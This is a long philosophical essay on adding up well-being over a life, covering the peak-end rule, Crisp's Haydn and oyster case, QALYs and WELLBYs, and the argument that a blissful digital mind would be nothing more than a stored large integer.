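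Velleman's example of a marriage tests separability more directly. Suppose your first ten years of marriage are unhappy. In one version of your life you divorce and are happy with someone else, and in the other the same marriage becomes happy. Every day is as good in one version as in the other. Velleman thinks the second version may still be better, because the bad years helped build the later happiness and so weren't wasted. If he's right, we can't know how much a bad year lowers the value of a life until we know what it leads to. King (2018) discusses the idea that well-being at a time and the goodness of a life are distinct values that need separate theories.

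Velleman is less convincing about childhood. He points out that if we add up moments, fifteen unhappy years permanently lower the highest value a life could reach, and he finds this hard to believe. But the life could still turn out to be excellent, and it doesn't seem strange to say that a happy childhood would have made it even better.

Rewarding an upward slope can also imply that extra suffering improves a life. Suppose we add a bonus to the sum, equal to 30 times the difference between the average of the last twenty years and that of the first twenty. If each of a person's first twenty years gets worse by 1 point, the sum falls by 20 but the bonus rises by 30, so her life scores 10 points higher. A multiplier below 20 avoids this. Velleman gives reasons to reject the sum but doesn't propose a formula to replace it.

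A hedonist could also say that *V* correctly measures how much good feeling a life contains, whatever story we tell about that life. Velleman's cases count only against the further claim that this amount is also how good the life was for the person.

### Remembered pain

Our preference for lives that end well might have something to do with memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people to hold a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, participants did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, but less so for most of them. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

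The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some more. If the pain is −8 at 14 °C and averages −7 while the water warms, the totals, counting in seconds, are −480 for the short trial and −690 for the long one. But suppose people remember only the worst and last moments, and average the two. If the pain is −6 at the end of the long trial, the long trial scores −7 and the short one −8. Psychologists call this way of averaging the *peak-end rule*, and call people's disregard for how long an experience lasted *duration neglect*.

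*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports the same neglect of duration when people judged film clips. In one experiment, 32 people rated pleasant and unpleasant clips while watching them and again after each clip. In another, 96 people watched the clips and later ranked them by how much each had contributed to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of the whole experience.

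In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, 154 patients reported their pain during colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their later judgements of the total pain were closely related to how bad it had been at its worst and in the last three minutes, but not to how long the procedure had lasted. Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, published in 2003. For about half the patients, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others, although it had taken longer.

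These results show how people remember pain and how they use those memories to choose. They don't show that the extra pain did no harm. To conclude that, we would have to assume that an experience is only as bad as we later judge it to have been. On that assumption, an operation without anaesthetic would be harmless if a drug later erased the patient's memory of it. The experiments don't prove that duration matters either, because we can call the choice of the longer trial a mistake only if we already think that more pain of this kind is worse.

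A doctor might still have a good reason to add a milder ending. Suppose it adds three minutes at −2 but spares the patient an hour of dread at −1 before his next colonoscopy. The ending causes 6 units of suffering and prevents 60, so it is worthwhile even if we only add up feelings. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, considers whether doctors should do this and argues that Kahneman's results pose no serious ethical dilemma.

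The experiments give us some reason to distrust our preference for lives that get better over time, because we may be giving too much weight to how a life ends. But the experiments don't explain the case of the election and the lottery, since the politician ends up equally well off in both.

### Haydn and the oyster

Adding up moments may give too much weight to duration, even if memory gives it too little. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven that must choose a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster whose only experience is mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks to be Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

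Suppose Haydn's 77-year life has an average value of *a* per year and the oyster's life has an average value of *b*. However faint the oyster's pleasure, its life is better once it lasts longer than 77*a*/*b* years. With averages of 10 and 0.01, that takes 77,000 years. If the oyster's pleasure is a thousand times fainter, it takes 77 million years.

In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) discusses an earlier version by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who gave the human a million years and still concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Kraut considers several ways to avoid this conclusion.

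Perhaps an oyster's pleasures don't add up for the oyster. It may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as something that will exist tomorrow, so each pleasure is good for it at the time without giving it more good over its life. The same reasoning seems wrong for pain. Newborn babies probably have no such idea of themselves either, yet an hour of pain is worse for a baby than a minute of it.

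Or perhaps each further year of mild pleasure adds less than the one before. Suppose the oyster's first year is worth 0.01, and each later year is worth 1% less than the last. Then the total never goes above 1, however long the oyster lives, while Haydn's is 770. But this requires us to value identical years differently. The oyster's thousandth year feels exactly like its first but is worth less than a twenty-thousandth as much, and if pain worked the same way, the thousandth year of a toothache would hardly matter.

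Kraut himself thinks the best human experiences belong to a higher order, so enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. He thinks we know this from experience and don't need to explain it. Similarly, he says, a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers.

This gives human goods lexical priority, so it faces the same objection from a chain of small steps as lexical views about suffering. Here the chain runs from Haydn's life to the oyster's. The comparison with students doesn't help much, because we usually judge students by their average, not their total. If we judged lives by their average, it would make no difference whether Haydn died at 77 or at 40, provided his years were equally good.

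Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests that even a hedonist can prefer Haydn's life on grounds of enjoyment. Someone who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* might say that no amount of cold lemonade could give her as much enjoyment, because her enjoyment came from the novel's wit and characters.

But Crisp then supposes that the angel can alter your desires so that, as an oyster, you want the oyster's pleasures very strongly. Crisp thinks that an experience is more enjoyable the more you want it, so he accepts that the hedonist must say the oyster's life would be better for you. He suggests that this seems wrong partly because we judge the two lives by the preferences we have now, and partly because we think creativity is valuable even when nobody enjoys it. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, says the oyster's life is better.

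### Goods other than feeling

If creativity, friendship and knowledge are good for us in themselves, adding up Haydn's pleasures leaves out some of what was good in his life. Kraut thinks the missing goods are aspects of experience other than pleasure. Someone who looked forward to hearing an orchestra would be disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

Other philosophers think some goods aren't experiences. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, compares a life full of pleasure, love and knowledge with a life in a computer simulation that feels the same to the person living it. If only feelings count, the two lives are equally good, but the real one seems better. This supports *pluralism*, the view that several kinds of things are good for us in themselves.

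A pluralist could calculate one total for feelings and another for everything else, then add the two. Pummer thinks this approach has trouble with lopsided lives, which score very badly on feelings and very well on other goods. Suppose a life contains no pleasure and 1,000 units of pain, but 5,000 units of knowledge, friendship and so on. The sum is 4,000, so the life seems excellent.

To rule this out, Pummer suggests the constraint that if a life contains no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, there is a limit to how good it can be, whatever else it contains. He also mentions a stronger constraint, that a life without any pleasure can't be good at all. Crisp defends something like this with the example of a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Other philosophers disagree,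 so Pummer relies mainly on the weaker constraint.

A pluralist could satisfy it by setting a threshold, so that other goods could make a life better without limit only if the life contained less than a certain amount of pain. But suppose two lives are identical except that one is just below the threshold and the other is exactly on it. If we add the same enormous amount of knowledge and friendship to both, the life below the threshold becomes vastly better than the other because of a tiny difference in pain. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity*.

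The pluralist could instead limit how much other goods can add to any life. In Pummer's example, they can never add more than 1,000:

| Life | Pleasure | Other goods | What the other goods add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Life P has 195 more units of other goods than life Q, and this makes it better by 699. Life V has almost 20 million more units than life W, but this makes it better by only 0.009. Pummer finds it implausible that such a huge difference would hardly matter when a much smaller one matters a lot.

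A pluralist might say that someone in terrible pain at every moment couldn't have much knowledge or friendship. Pummer replies that we can imagine a being who has a very pleasant life full of these goods, and then imagine replacing all its pleasures with equally intense pains while leaving everything else the same. He admits that some philosophers will doubt that this is possible.

Hedonism avoids the problem because, on that view, goods other than pleasure never add anything. But the limit seems easier to accept than Pummer suggests. Another close friend makes more difference to someone with two than to someone with thousands, and the same could be true of knowledge. Pummer also acknowledges that his argument is incomplete. A similar constraint might apply to lives in which every desire is frustrated, and this could favour the theory that satisfying our desires is the only thing that is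 good for us.

He adds that hedonists also face hypersensitivity if they think a certain amount of intense pleasure is better than any amount of mild pleasure. So a hedonist who wants to avoid hypersensitivity can't use this view to reject the conclusion that a long enough oyster life is better than a human life.

### How health economists value a year of life

Health services have to compare treatments that help people live longer with treatments that help them live better. Economists often do this with quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply the number of years someone lives by a weight for her health, where full health is 1 and death is 0. Ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. This is also a sum over time, but the weights come from people's choices.

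One way to find the weights is the *time trade-off*. Researchers ask someone to choose between ten years with, say, chronic pain and a shorter life in full health. If seven healthy years seem just as good to her as ten years with the pain, each year with the pain gets a weight of 0.7.

In the *standard gamble*, she chooses between living with the pain for certain and having a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. If she is indifferent when the risk of death is 10%, the weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The two methods could give different weights for the same person. If she dislikes risk, she will accept only a small chance of death, which raises the weight in the gamble. If she cares less about the distant future, she will give up more years at the end of her life, which lowers the weight in the time trade-off.

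Both methods can give negative weights to states that people consider worse than death. In the gamble, people choose between certain death and a treatment that leads either to full health or to the bad state. If someone is indifferent when the chance of full health is 20%, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8*u*, so the bad state's weight *u* is −0.25. In the time trade-off, researchers can put ten healthy years before ten years in the bad state. If someone judges those twenty years to be only as good as six healthy years, then 10 + 10*u* = 6, so the weight is −0.4.

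The weights are decision utilities for imagined lives, so they don't directly measure how those lives feel. A weight of 0 means death rather than the hedonic zero, and a weight of 1 means full health rather than great happiness.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) describes three imaginary people who could all get a weight of 1 because they are healthy. But when participants guessed each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, the median answers were 10, 8 and 6.

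A newer measure, the well-being-adjusted life year or WELLBY, multiplies years by life satisfaction instead. This covers more than health, but as the Happier Lives Institute points out, life satisfaction is an evaluation, whereas hedonists take happiness to consist of feelings.

### Equal steps on a survey

The WELLBY treats every step on the scale as equally valuable. Cooper and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by asking 300 people in the UK to choose between imaginary lives. In one gamble, they could have a life that people typically rated 8, or take a chance between a life rated 10 and a life rated 6. The risk of getting the worse life started at 50%, then fell to 20%, 10%, and so on down to one in a million.

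If a step from 8 to 10 is worth as much as a step from 6 to 8, a 50% risk is fair. But 79% of participants were more cautious than this. For the median participant, the researchers estimated that falling two points mattered 2.2 times as much as rising two points. If we give 6 a utility of 0 and 10 a utility of 1, then 8 has a utility of about 0.69 for this participant, not 0.5.

The figure of 2.2 is imprecise. The researchers' method assigns it to anyone who refuses a 50% risk and accepts a 20% risk. Such a person might be indifferent at any risk in between, so the real ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4.

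This is consistent with the evidence that people space their survey answers evenly. Cooper and colleagues argue that the steps can seem equal to people and still have unequal utility. The difference might come from a dislike of risk, and partly from people exaggerating small chances. When the researchers adjusted for this exaggeration, the difference shrank but didn't disappear.

How we convert life satisfaction scores into value can make a considerable difference to policy. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but the researchers calculated from the median participants' choices about personal risk that it would be just as good if everyone were at 6.80. A policy that moved one person from 8 to 10 and another from 8 to 6 would leave the average unchanged, but most participants' choices suggest that it would make things worse.

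### What counts as a neutral life

To add up years of life satisfaction, we also have to decide which score is neutral. Suppose someone lives for 80 years and reports a score of 3 out of 10 throughout. The same survey answers make her life worth 240 if 0 is neutral, 80 if 2 is neutral, and −160 if 5 is neutral.

For a hedonist who adds up feelings, a life is neutral if its feelings sum to zero. This includes a life in which nothing ever feels good or bad. Many pluralists would say that such a life could still be good if it contained enough friendship and knowledge, but someone who accepts Pummer's stronger constraint would deny this.

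A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* suggests that a zombie's life can't be good or bad for the zombie. If so, a life without any consciousness has no score, rather than a score of zero.

We could also compare a life with not existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a life of constant, terrible agony as worse for the person than no life at all. A neutral life would then be neither better nor worse than no life. But someone who never exists has no feelings to add up, so we can't simply compare two totals. Philosophers also disagree about which lives are better than not existing. According to the encyclopedia, David Benatar thinks that existence always has negative value overall for anyone who can have well-being.

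We could try to find the neutral point by asking people when they would rather be dead. Cooper and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study by Tessa Peasgood and others rated death about equal to a 2 on the life satisfaction scale. But their own participants were very reluctant to risk death even when the alternative was a life at 2.

Someone might want to stay alive because she is afraid of dying or wants to see her daughter grow up, even if she expects most of her days to be bad. She could therefore prefer living to dying at a level of satisfaction where her pain outweighs her pleasure. We also couldn't infer from her choice whether it would be good to create a new person with equally bad days, who doesn't yet have a daughter or a fear of dying.

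## The argument that a blissful mind is only a large integer

A hedonist who adds up feelings would favour wireheading someone (turning his pleasure up as far as it will go) over giving him good work, close friends and a peaceful retirement if wireheading produced more pleasure. But if his pleasure is just a number, and his work, friends and memories add nothing to it, keeping the number without him would be just as good.

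The large-integer argument is a reductio, meaning that it derives something absurd from a set of premises to show that at least one of them is false:

1. **Hedonism:** only hedonic value matters.
2. **Register:** the hedonic value of a wireheaded mind is the number it registers.
3. **Sufficiency:** nothing else about the mind matters, so the number would be worth as much without it.
4. Therefore, an integer of that size, stored in any machine, is worth as much as the blissful mind.

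An ordinary phone can store an integer with billions of digits. If a blissful mind were only a large integer, storing such an integer would do more good than curing every disease.

Sufficiency is a separate claim from Hedonism, because it is about what has to exist for there to be any pleasure, not about which things are good. Someone can think that only pleasure matters and also that there is no pleasure without attention, memory or a body.

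The argument has no obvious originator. Several people reached versions of it while thinking about something else, and they disagree about which premise to reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, rejects Hedonism. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he says we should care about the things that make us happy, and not only for the happiness they bring. Kraut, who values more in an experience than its pleasure, would agree.

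People who want to fill the universe with hedonium accept Hedonism and reject Register, because they value blissful experience. Persson would also reject Register, since he doesn't think the intensity of a feeling has a numerical value. Armstrong (2015) rejects Sufficiency in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, because he thinks a symbol for happiness means nothing without an agent that connects it to a world.

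*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives another reason to reject Register. It defines a program's happiness as how much better things turn out than the program expected, not as the reward itself. A program that expected a reward of 10^100 and got exactly that would have a happiness of zero. Happiness is still a number under this definition, but it is the difference between an outcome and an expectation, so an integer in a machine that expects nothing doesn't qualify.

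### A digital pleasure centre

People get used to good things: the thrill of a new sports car, for example, fades within weeks. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2009) asks whether someone with a very long life could offset this effect by making life noticeably better every year, say by 10%.

A brain that registered pleasure by releasing a chemical would soon run out of room if its pleasure kept growing. Yudkowsky supposes, not very seriously, that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitter about as dense as water. If the dose grew by 10% a year, in less than 1,200 years it would have the mass of 100 million suns and collapse into a black hole.

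He then imagines a brain that stores the intensity of its pleasure as a 64-bit number, in a format that computers commonly use for decimals. The format resembles scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, 11 bits give a whole number *E* that sets the exponent, and 52 bits give a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. For values of *E* from 1 to 2046, the number is

±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 1023).

The largest number a 64-bit floating-point format can hold is about 1.8 × 10^308. A pleasure that started at 1 and grew by 10% a year would take almost 7,500 years to reach that limit, and the brain could then switch to a longer format.

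This brain would be at the mercy of single bits. Stray particles from space occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and Yudkowsky jokes that the brain would need shielding from them. The results depend on which bit flips:

| Pleasure before | Bit that flips | Pleasure after |
|---|---|---|
| 10^308 | Sign | −10^308 |
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |
| 1 | Top exponent bit | Infinity |
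| 1.5 | Top exponent bit | "Not a number", a code for invalid results |
| 2 | Next exponent bit | 2^513, about 2.7 × 10^154 |

Yudkowsky writes that someone who starts at 1 could become 10^154 times happier when one bit flips, but this figure is correct only for someone who starts at 2. For the number 2, *E* is 1024, which is 10000000000 in binary. Flipping the second bit from the left adds 512 to the exponent, which multiplies the pleasure by 2^512, or about 10^154. For the number 1, *E* is 1023, or 01111111111. Flipping the top bit gives eleven ones, which the format reserves for infinity and invalid results, and flipping any other exponent bit makes the number smaller. The slip doesn't affect his point that a tiny physical change could make an astronomical difference to the number.

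The format also rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits, so once the register reaches 10^16, adding 1 leaves it unchanged. At 10^308, the smallest possible step is about 2 × 10^292, so adding the pleasure of the best moment of an ordinary human life would leave the number unchanged too. Yudkowsky asks how the mind could feel such a pleasure if its pleasure consists only of the bits, and someone who accepts Register has to say that it couldn't.

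Rounding also breaks the addition that Bentham's method relies on. Suppose the register holds 10^16 and we add two pleasures of 1, one after the other. Rounding discards each one, so the register still holds 10^16. If we add them as a single pleasure of 2, it holds 10^16 + 2. The total then depends on how we group the pleasures, which shouldn't affect a sum.

Yudkowsky doesn't think these oddities settle the question, because he doesn't know what it would take to turn a set of bits into an experience. He allows that writing a larger number in a digital pleasure centre might create pleasure as real as ours. In that case, he says, we have "got it made". We could even use a notation in which a few symbols stand for numbers too long to write out. In up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 means 3^(3^3), which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑4 has more than 3 trillion digits.

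Alternatively, pleasure might require hardware in proportion to its amount, such as one neuron for each unit. In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, value grows with the cube of the brain's size and a person needs a 2% improvement every year. The brain must then grow tenfold every 350 years, and it uses up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe after 28,000 years. But if only a stored number had to grow, and each atom could hold one bit, the same atoms would take about 3.5 × 10^81 years to fill.

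He also mentions Weber's law, according to which people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough relative to the original stimulus. This makes it hard to read the amount of pleasure from the register. Suppose the mind notices each rise of 10%. Going from 1 to the top of the 64-bit format then takes about 7,450 noticeable steps. Edgeworth's method counts every step as equal, so by that method the mind has gained about 7,450 units of pleasure, not 10^308. Two people who agree about every bit in the machine could therefore differ by a factor of more than 10^300 in how much pleasure they think it has.

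### Value that doubles with every bit

Babel (2021), in *Artificial Suffering and Pascal's Mugging*, arrived at a similar idea during a university course on reinforcement learning. Essays by the researcher Brian Tomasik had persuaded Babel that the simple programs people train in such courses might matter morally, though only a tiny amount. As a precaution, Babel thought of adding an enormous number to every reward a program receives. If the program can feel happiness, there is a small probability that its happiness rises in proportion to the number.

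Computer memory costs little, and the largest integer it can hold grows exponentially with the number of bits. With *n* bits, it can hold any whole number up to 2^*n* − 1, so a kilobyte (8,192 bits) can hold a number of about 10^2466. Adding a second kilobyte roughly squares that limit. Babel assumed that the benefits of other ways of improving the world grow much more slowly with the resources we put into them. If so, the best thing an altruist could do would be to train programs with huge rewards.

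Doubting that happiness follows the stored number doesn't help much. Even if the chance that it does is only one in 10^100, adding 42 bytes multiplies the number by more than 10^100, which makes up for the doubt. This is why Babel compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

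Carl Shulman replied that the recommendation doesn't follow even if we are certain that value grows this way. Today's computers would then hardly matter compared with those of the distant future. A computer the size of Jupiter might ordinarily be 10^40 times as important as a human life, but on Babel's assumption it could be 2^(10^40) times as important. It would therefore make more sense to protect the chance of such a future than to train programs now. Our world might also be a simulation run by someone with far more computing power, and influencing them could matter even more. Shulman thought that puzzles like this are a reason to build a wiser and more stable society that can deal with them, rather than to start storing numbers.

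Shulman's reply is a good answer to the question of what to do. If today's largest computers hold 10^18 bits, raising the chance of building the Jupiter-sized computer by one in 2^(10^39) would be worth more than filling them all. But the reply grants the strange claim about value for the sake of argument, so it doesn't show whether the claim is true, and someone who thought the conclusion absurd for a university computer is unlikely to find it less absurd for a Jupiter-sized one.

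Tomasik offered a different reply. He thinks the scale of the rewards doesn't matter if it doesn't change how the program behaves. He also thought the uncertainty was moral rather than factual, since we may know everything the machine does and still be unsure whether to care more when the number is larger. In that case, he argued, we shouldn't favor a moral view just because more is at stake under it. Murder may be infinitely bad under one moral theory and only finitely bad under another, but the infinity doesn't oblige us to follow the first. Someone who believes there is a fact about how happy the program is won't accept this reply, because she thinks the uncertainty is factual.

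Another respondent suggested that extra happiness might be worth less and less, or nothing after a certain point. If value grew with the logarithm of happiness, for example, each extra bit would add the same amount of value, and a kilobyte would be worth about 8,192 times as much as a single bit. But if we treated pain the same way, a pain of 10^2466 would be only 8,192 times as bad as a pain of 2.

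Exponential growth is also an unusual assumption about how value depends on the size of a mind. *On moral scaling laws* discusses several possibilities, starting with the view that a mind's complexity makes no difference to how much it matters. The choice can greatly affect our priorities. For example, shrimp might suffer 10% as much as humans in similar states, or only about 0.001% as much, which is roughly the ratio of their neurons to ours. These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, while under Babel's assumption one extra kilobyte can change a mind's value by a factor of 10^2466.

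Babel's argument depends on how the machine writes its numbers. Tomasik pointed out that an integer isn't the most compact choice. A program could store an exponent instead, or use the code for infinity that many programming languages provide. Suppose every bit in a kilobyte of memory is set to 1:

| How we read the kilobyte | Number it stands for |
|---|---|
| As tally marks | 8,192 |
| As an ordinary binary integer | About 10^2466 |
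| As a power to which to raise 2 | About 2^(10^2466) |
| As a code for infinity | Infinity |

The memory is in the same physical state in every row, so value grows exponentially with memory under only one reading. A believer in Babel's argument has to explain why the program's happiness should follow that reading. She might say that the rest of the program determines the right reading, because it adds and compares the rewards as binary integers. This is sensible, but it means that the bits have a numerical size only because of how the rest of the program uses them.

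### A switch with two labels

A contributor to the EA Forum described a one-bit version of the argument while criticising the idea that we can tell how happy an unfamiliar mind is by how well it satisfies its reward function. By that measure, a machine that rewarded itself for making paperclips would be very happy in a universe full of paperclips, but few people would call such a universe wonderful. The contributor also suggested a simpler case, an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other labelled "pain". Moving the switch to "pleasure" doesn't seem to do anybody any good.

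The labels are not enough. If they were, we could turn suffering into happiness by swapping the labels. And a kilobyte of memory is 8,192 switches, so we may wonder why it should matter more than one switch does.

The example shows that calling a switch pleasant doesn't make it pleasant, but it doesn't show that many switches working together can't produce pleasure. A single neuron probably feels nothing either, but a brain, which consists largely of neurons, can feel pleasure. If a computer could simulate a brain in enough detail to have experiences, it would use a great many switches.

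The sign of a stored number can also depend on the program that reads it. If 64 bits are all set to 1, a program that doesn't use negative integers reads them as 2^64 − 1, about 1.8 × 10^19, while a program that does usually reads them as −1. A program that uses the decimal format of Yudkowsky's brain reads them as "not a number". If these bits measured pleasure, the machine could contain vast bliss, mild pain or neither, depending on the program.

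This is a serious problem for Sufficiency, because without the programs and circuits that use the bits, there is no fact about which integer the machine is storing. We could repair the argument by adding just enough machinery to settle which integer it is, such as the parts of a pocket calculator that add and compare numbers. The argument would then imply that a calculator displaying a large number is worth as much as a blissful mind, which is still absurd. But we would be conceding that something besides the number is necessary, and the remaining dispute would be about how much more is needed.

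The contributor's own solution was to value the experiences of other minds to the extent that they resemble human experience. This removes the switch, but a commenter thought it went too far. If we had never had humour or the enjoyment of food, we would have dismissed them under this rule when we found them in another species. It would also lead us to undervalue any future experience that was better than ours in an unfamiliar way.

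### A reading and what it measures

A thermometer's reading measures how warm a room is, but it is not the heat itself. If you hold a match to the bulb, the reading goes up while the room stays about as warm as before. Similarly, a number can represent how much pleasure someone feels without being that pleasure.

This exposes an ambiguity in Register. "The hedonic value of this mind is 10^100" could mean that the mind's pleasure has that size, as a rod can be 20 inches long, or that the pleasure consists of the number. A hedonist who thinks pleasure comes in amounts only needs the first reading. It doesn't follow that the same number has value elsewhere, just as writing "20 inches" on paper doesn't make a rod.

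Wireheading is ambiguous in the same way. An electrode in the brain might make someone feel bliss, which is like heating the room, or it might only change some signal that normally goes with bliss, which is like holding a match to the thermometer. A hedonist has a reason to want the bliss but not the signal. Similarly, an imaginary machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to change its paperclip counter to a trillion if it could predict the results of its actions, because the change wouldn't create any paperclips.

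But the thermometer comparison assumes that there is something besides the number to measure, and in a digital mind there might not be. The number in a thermostat records the temperature and also switches the heating on and off. A reward number likewise steers what a program learns. If the bits in a digital pleasure centre do everything that pleasure does, it isn't obvious that there is a further feeling for them to measure.

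People who think a blissful mind is more than a large integer have to say what else it could be. *How understanding valence could help make future AIs*, a paper on what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant, suggests that happiness is a property of conscious states as a whole, and that it probably depends on how the system is built. If so, copying the number into a different machine wouldn't copy the happiness.

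Moen's comparison between pleasantness and loudness leads to a similar result. Pleasantness requires an experience, just as loudness requires a sound. A stored integer would be like the volume setting on an amplifier with no speakers. We could turn it up as high as we liked without making any noise.

### From a person to a pattern

Few people would defend Sufficiency if asked directly, but Jeff Kaufman's *Value of a Computational Process?* (2012) approaches it gradually. It begins with a future person who has a terrible accident. Doctors scan her brain and run it as a program on a computer, and Kaufman thinks she still counts as a person. She then asks to be left alone and cuts off all contact. Someone suggests turning her off and using the computer for something else, since nobody will know the difference. This seems wrong, so the program must be valuable for its own sake.

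Kaufman then asks what else might be valuable, such as running many copies of the program, running it faster or slower, or repeating its happiest few moments. He also asks whether simpler patterns might produce more value than a whole human mind for the same resources. He presents these as strange questions that arise when he tries to break his idea of value into simpler parts, not as conclusions.

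The hermit's life matters even though it affects nobody else, but she still has her thoughts, memories and plans. Removing most of what is in her mind is very different from cutting it off from the world, and the example gives us no reason to think we could do so without loss. To get from the hermit to an integer, we would need to show that each thing we take away from her contributes nothing to her pleasure.

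One of Kaufman's critics thought his reasoning went wrong much earlier. Programmers often treat two programs as interchangeable if they take the same input, give the same output and have no other effects. By that standard, a program that repeats a blissful moment forever, with no input or output, is interchangeable with one that does nothing, so we could produce unlimited bliss without running anything.

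The same objection would apply to a person lying still in the dark with a pleasant daydream. She may have no input or output for a while, but that doesn't make her equivalent to an empty bed. The critic's standard is useful when we only care about what a program does for its users, but two programs with the same output can differ greatly in what happens inside them.

The critic had a better point about copies. Suppose two processors carry out the same blissful computation in step, so that one can take over if the other fails. It isn't clear whether there are two pleasures or one. It's also unclear how many there are if the computer runs the program once, saves the result and looks it up every time after that. Another writer imagines a flat computer with very thick wires that carry a signal of pleasure. We could slice it lengthwise into two thinner computers, each running the same program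 as before. The writer suggests that this wouldn't add any pleasure, and concludes that many identical wireheads might be worth little more than one.

These questions become ridiculous when applied to a bare integer. If each stored copy counted, backing up a file would double the bliss it held. A defender of digital minds doesn't have to accept that, but she needs a rule for counting those minds.

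### Symbols that need a world

Armstrong considers a very simple attempt at hedonium, a program with a counter called "My_happiness" that either keeps rising or is fixed at the highest possible value. The program repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. He asks what would happen if the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings. A universe full of these programs would change from the best possible one to the worst, even though nothing in the machines had changed.

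Armstrong thinks the counter has this problem because its connection to happiness is only a label. To explain what is missing, he compares Napoleon's brain during a battle with artificial versions of it that interact with a real or simulated world, and with a brain that forms by chance in empty space and goes through exactly the same states. The philosopher John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and on Armstrong's reading he would separate the biological brain from all the others. Armstrong instead separates the chance brain from the rest, because its thoughts correspond to nothing around it, while the thoughts of Napoleon and the artificial versions help them predict the battle.

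For a symbol to mean something, then, the agent that uses it has to be connected to a world in the right way. Armstrong suggests three signs that this is so:

- **Prediction.** An agent that understands battles should expect people to die in them. It shouldn't expect a battle to put on a dress.
- **Structure.** The connections among an agent's symbols may be so rich that only one sensible interpretation fits them all.
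- **Typical features.** If a symbol stands for nostalgia about childhood, seeing a house like the agent's first home should activate it. This is better evidence if nobody programmed that response directly.

Armstrong argues that a program would need a great deal of machinery to pass. Suppose its blissful experience involves building on a happy memory. If it has only a token called "memory", we could rename the token "spatula" and have no way to detect the mistake. The program has to store experiences, retrieve them and use them, so that an outside observer would conclude that "spatula" means memory. Expectations are harder still, because they can be right or wrong and the agent can learn from them. If we run the same blissful moment again and again, the program's expectations are always right or always wrong, and Armstrong doubts that they are still expectations.

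He concludes that real hedonium would have to be much more complicated than people imagine. It might consist of extremely happy agents who explore, choose and learn. He probably wouldn't object to a universe full of them, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for them.

Armstrong's reply works well against a bare integer, which predicts nothing and has no connections to other symbols, but it is less convincing as an account of pleasure. A commenter pointed out that meaningful thoughts and feelings may require different things. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, has proposed that a conscious mental state must, among other conditions, be available to guide attention and action and be part of what the system experiences as the present. Such conditions might require a fairly complex mind, but an animal could meet them without understanding much about the world.

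Pain makes the gap easier to see, because an agent can be hurting even if its words don't refer to anything. A newborn baby understands and predicts very little, but we don't doubt that it feels pain. If the brain in empty space really went through the same states as the brain of a soldier with a broken leg, it would seem reckless to assume that it felt nothing because its leg didn't exist.

Another commenter asked about wireheaded humans. We could presumably fill the universe with people who feel intense pleasure and do almost nothing else, and their pleasure would be real even if their lives weren't worth much. Armstrong replied that if they never use their memories or have other experiences, we could cut out those parts of their brains without changing anything, so in a sense those parts are already gone. This may show that they no longer live human lives, but it doesn't show that they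 have stopped feeling pleasure.

### The case for hedonium

Advocates of hedonium can agree that an integer is worthless. One of them, writing on LessWrong, describes a universe full of conscious devices, each simulating the experience of an enlightened monk at the height of bliss. A number in a file isn't conscious, so it isn't an example of what the advocate values. A stamp collector with 5,000 stamps likewise has no reason to want the number 5,000 written in a notebook.

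The advocate's positive argument is that people dislike the idea because they confuse value with things that usually accompany it. In one example, Jack chooses between a large pile of $1 bills and a smaller pile of $100 bills. He can't see the denominations, so he picks the large pile. If he had only ever seen $1 bills, he might struggle to understand why a pile's size differs from its value. The advocate thinks we make two similar mistakes about hedonium.

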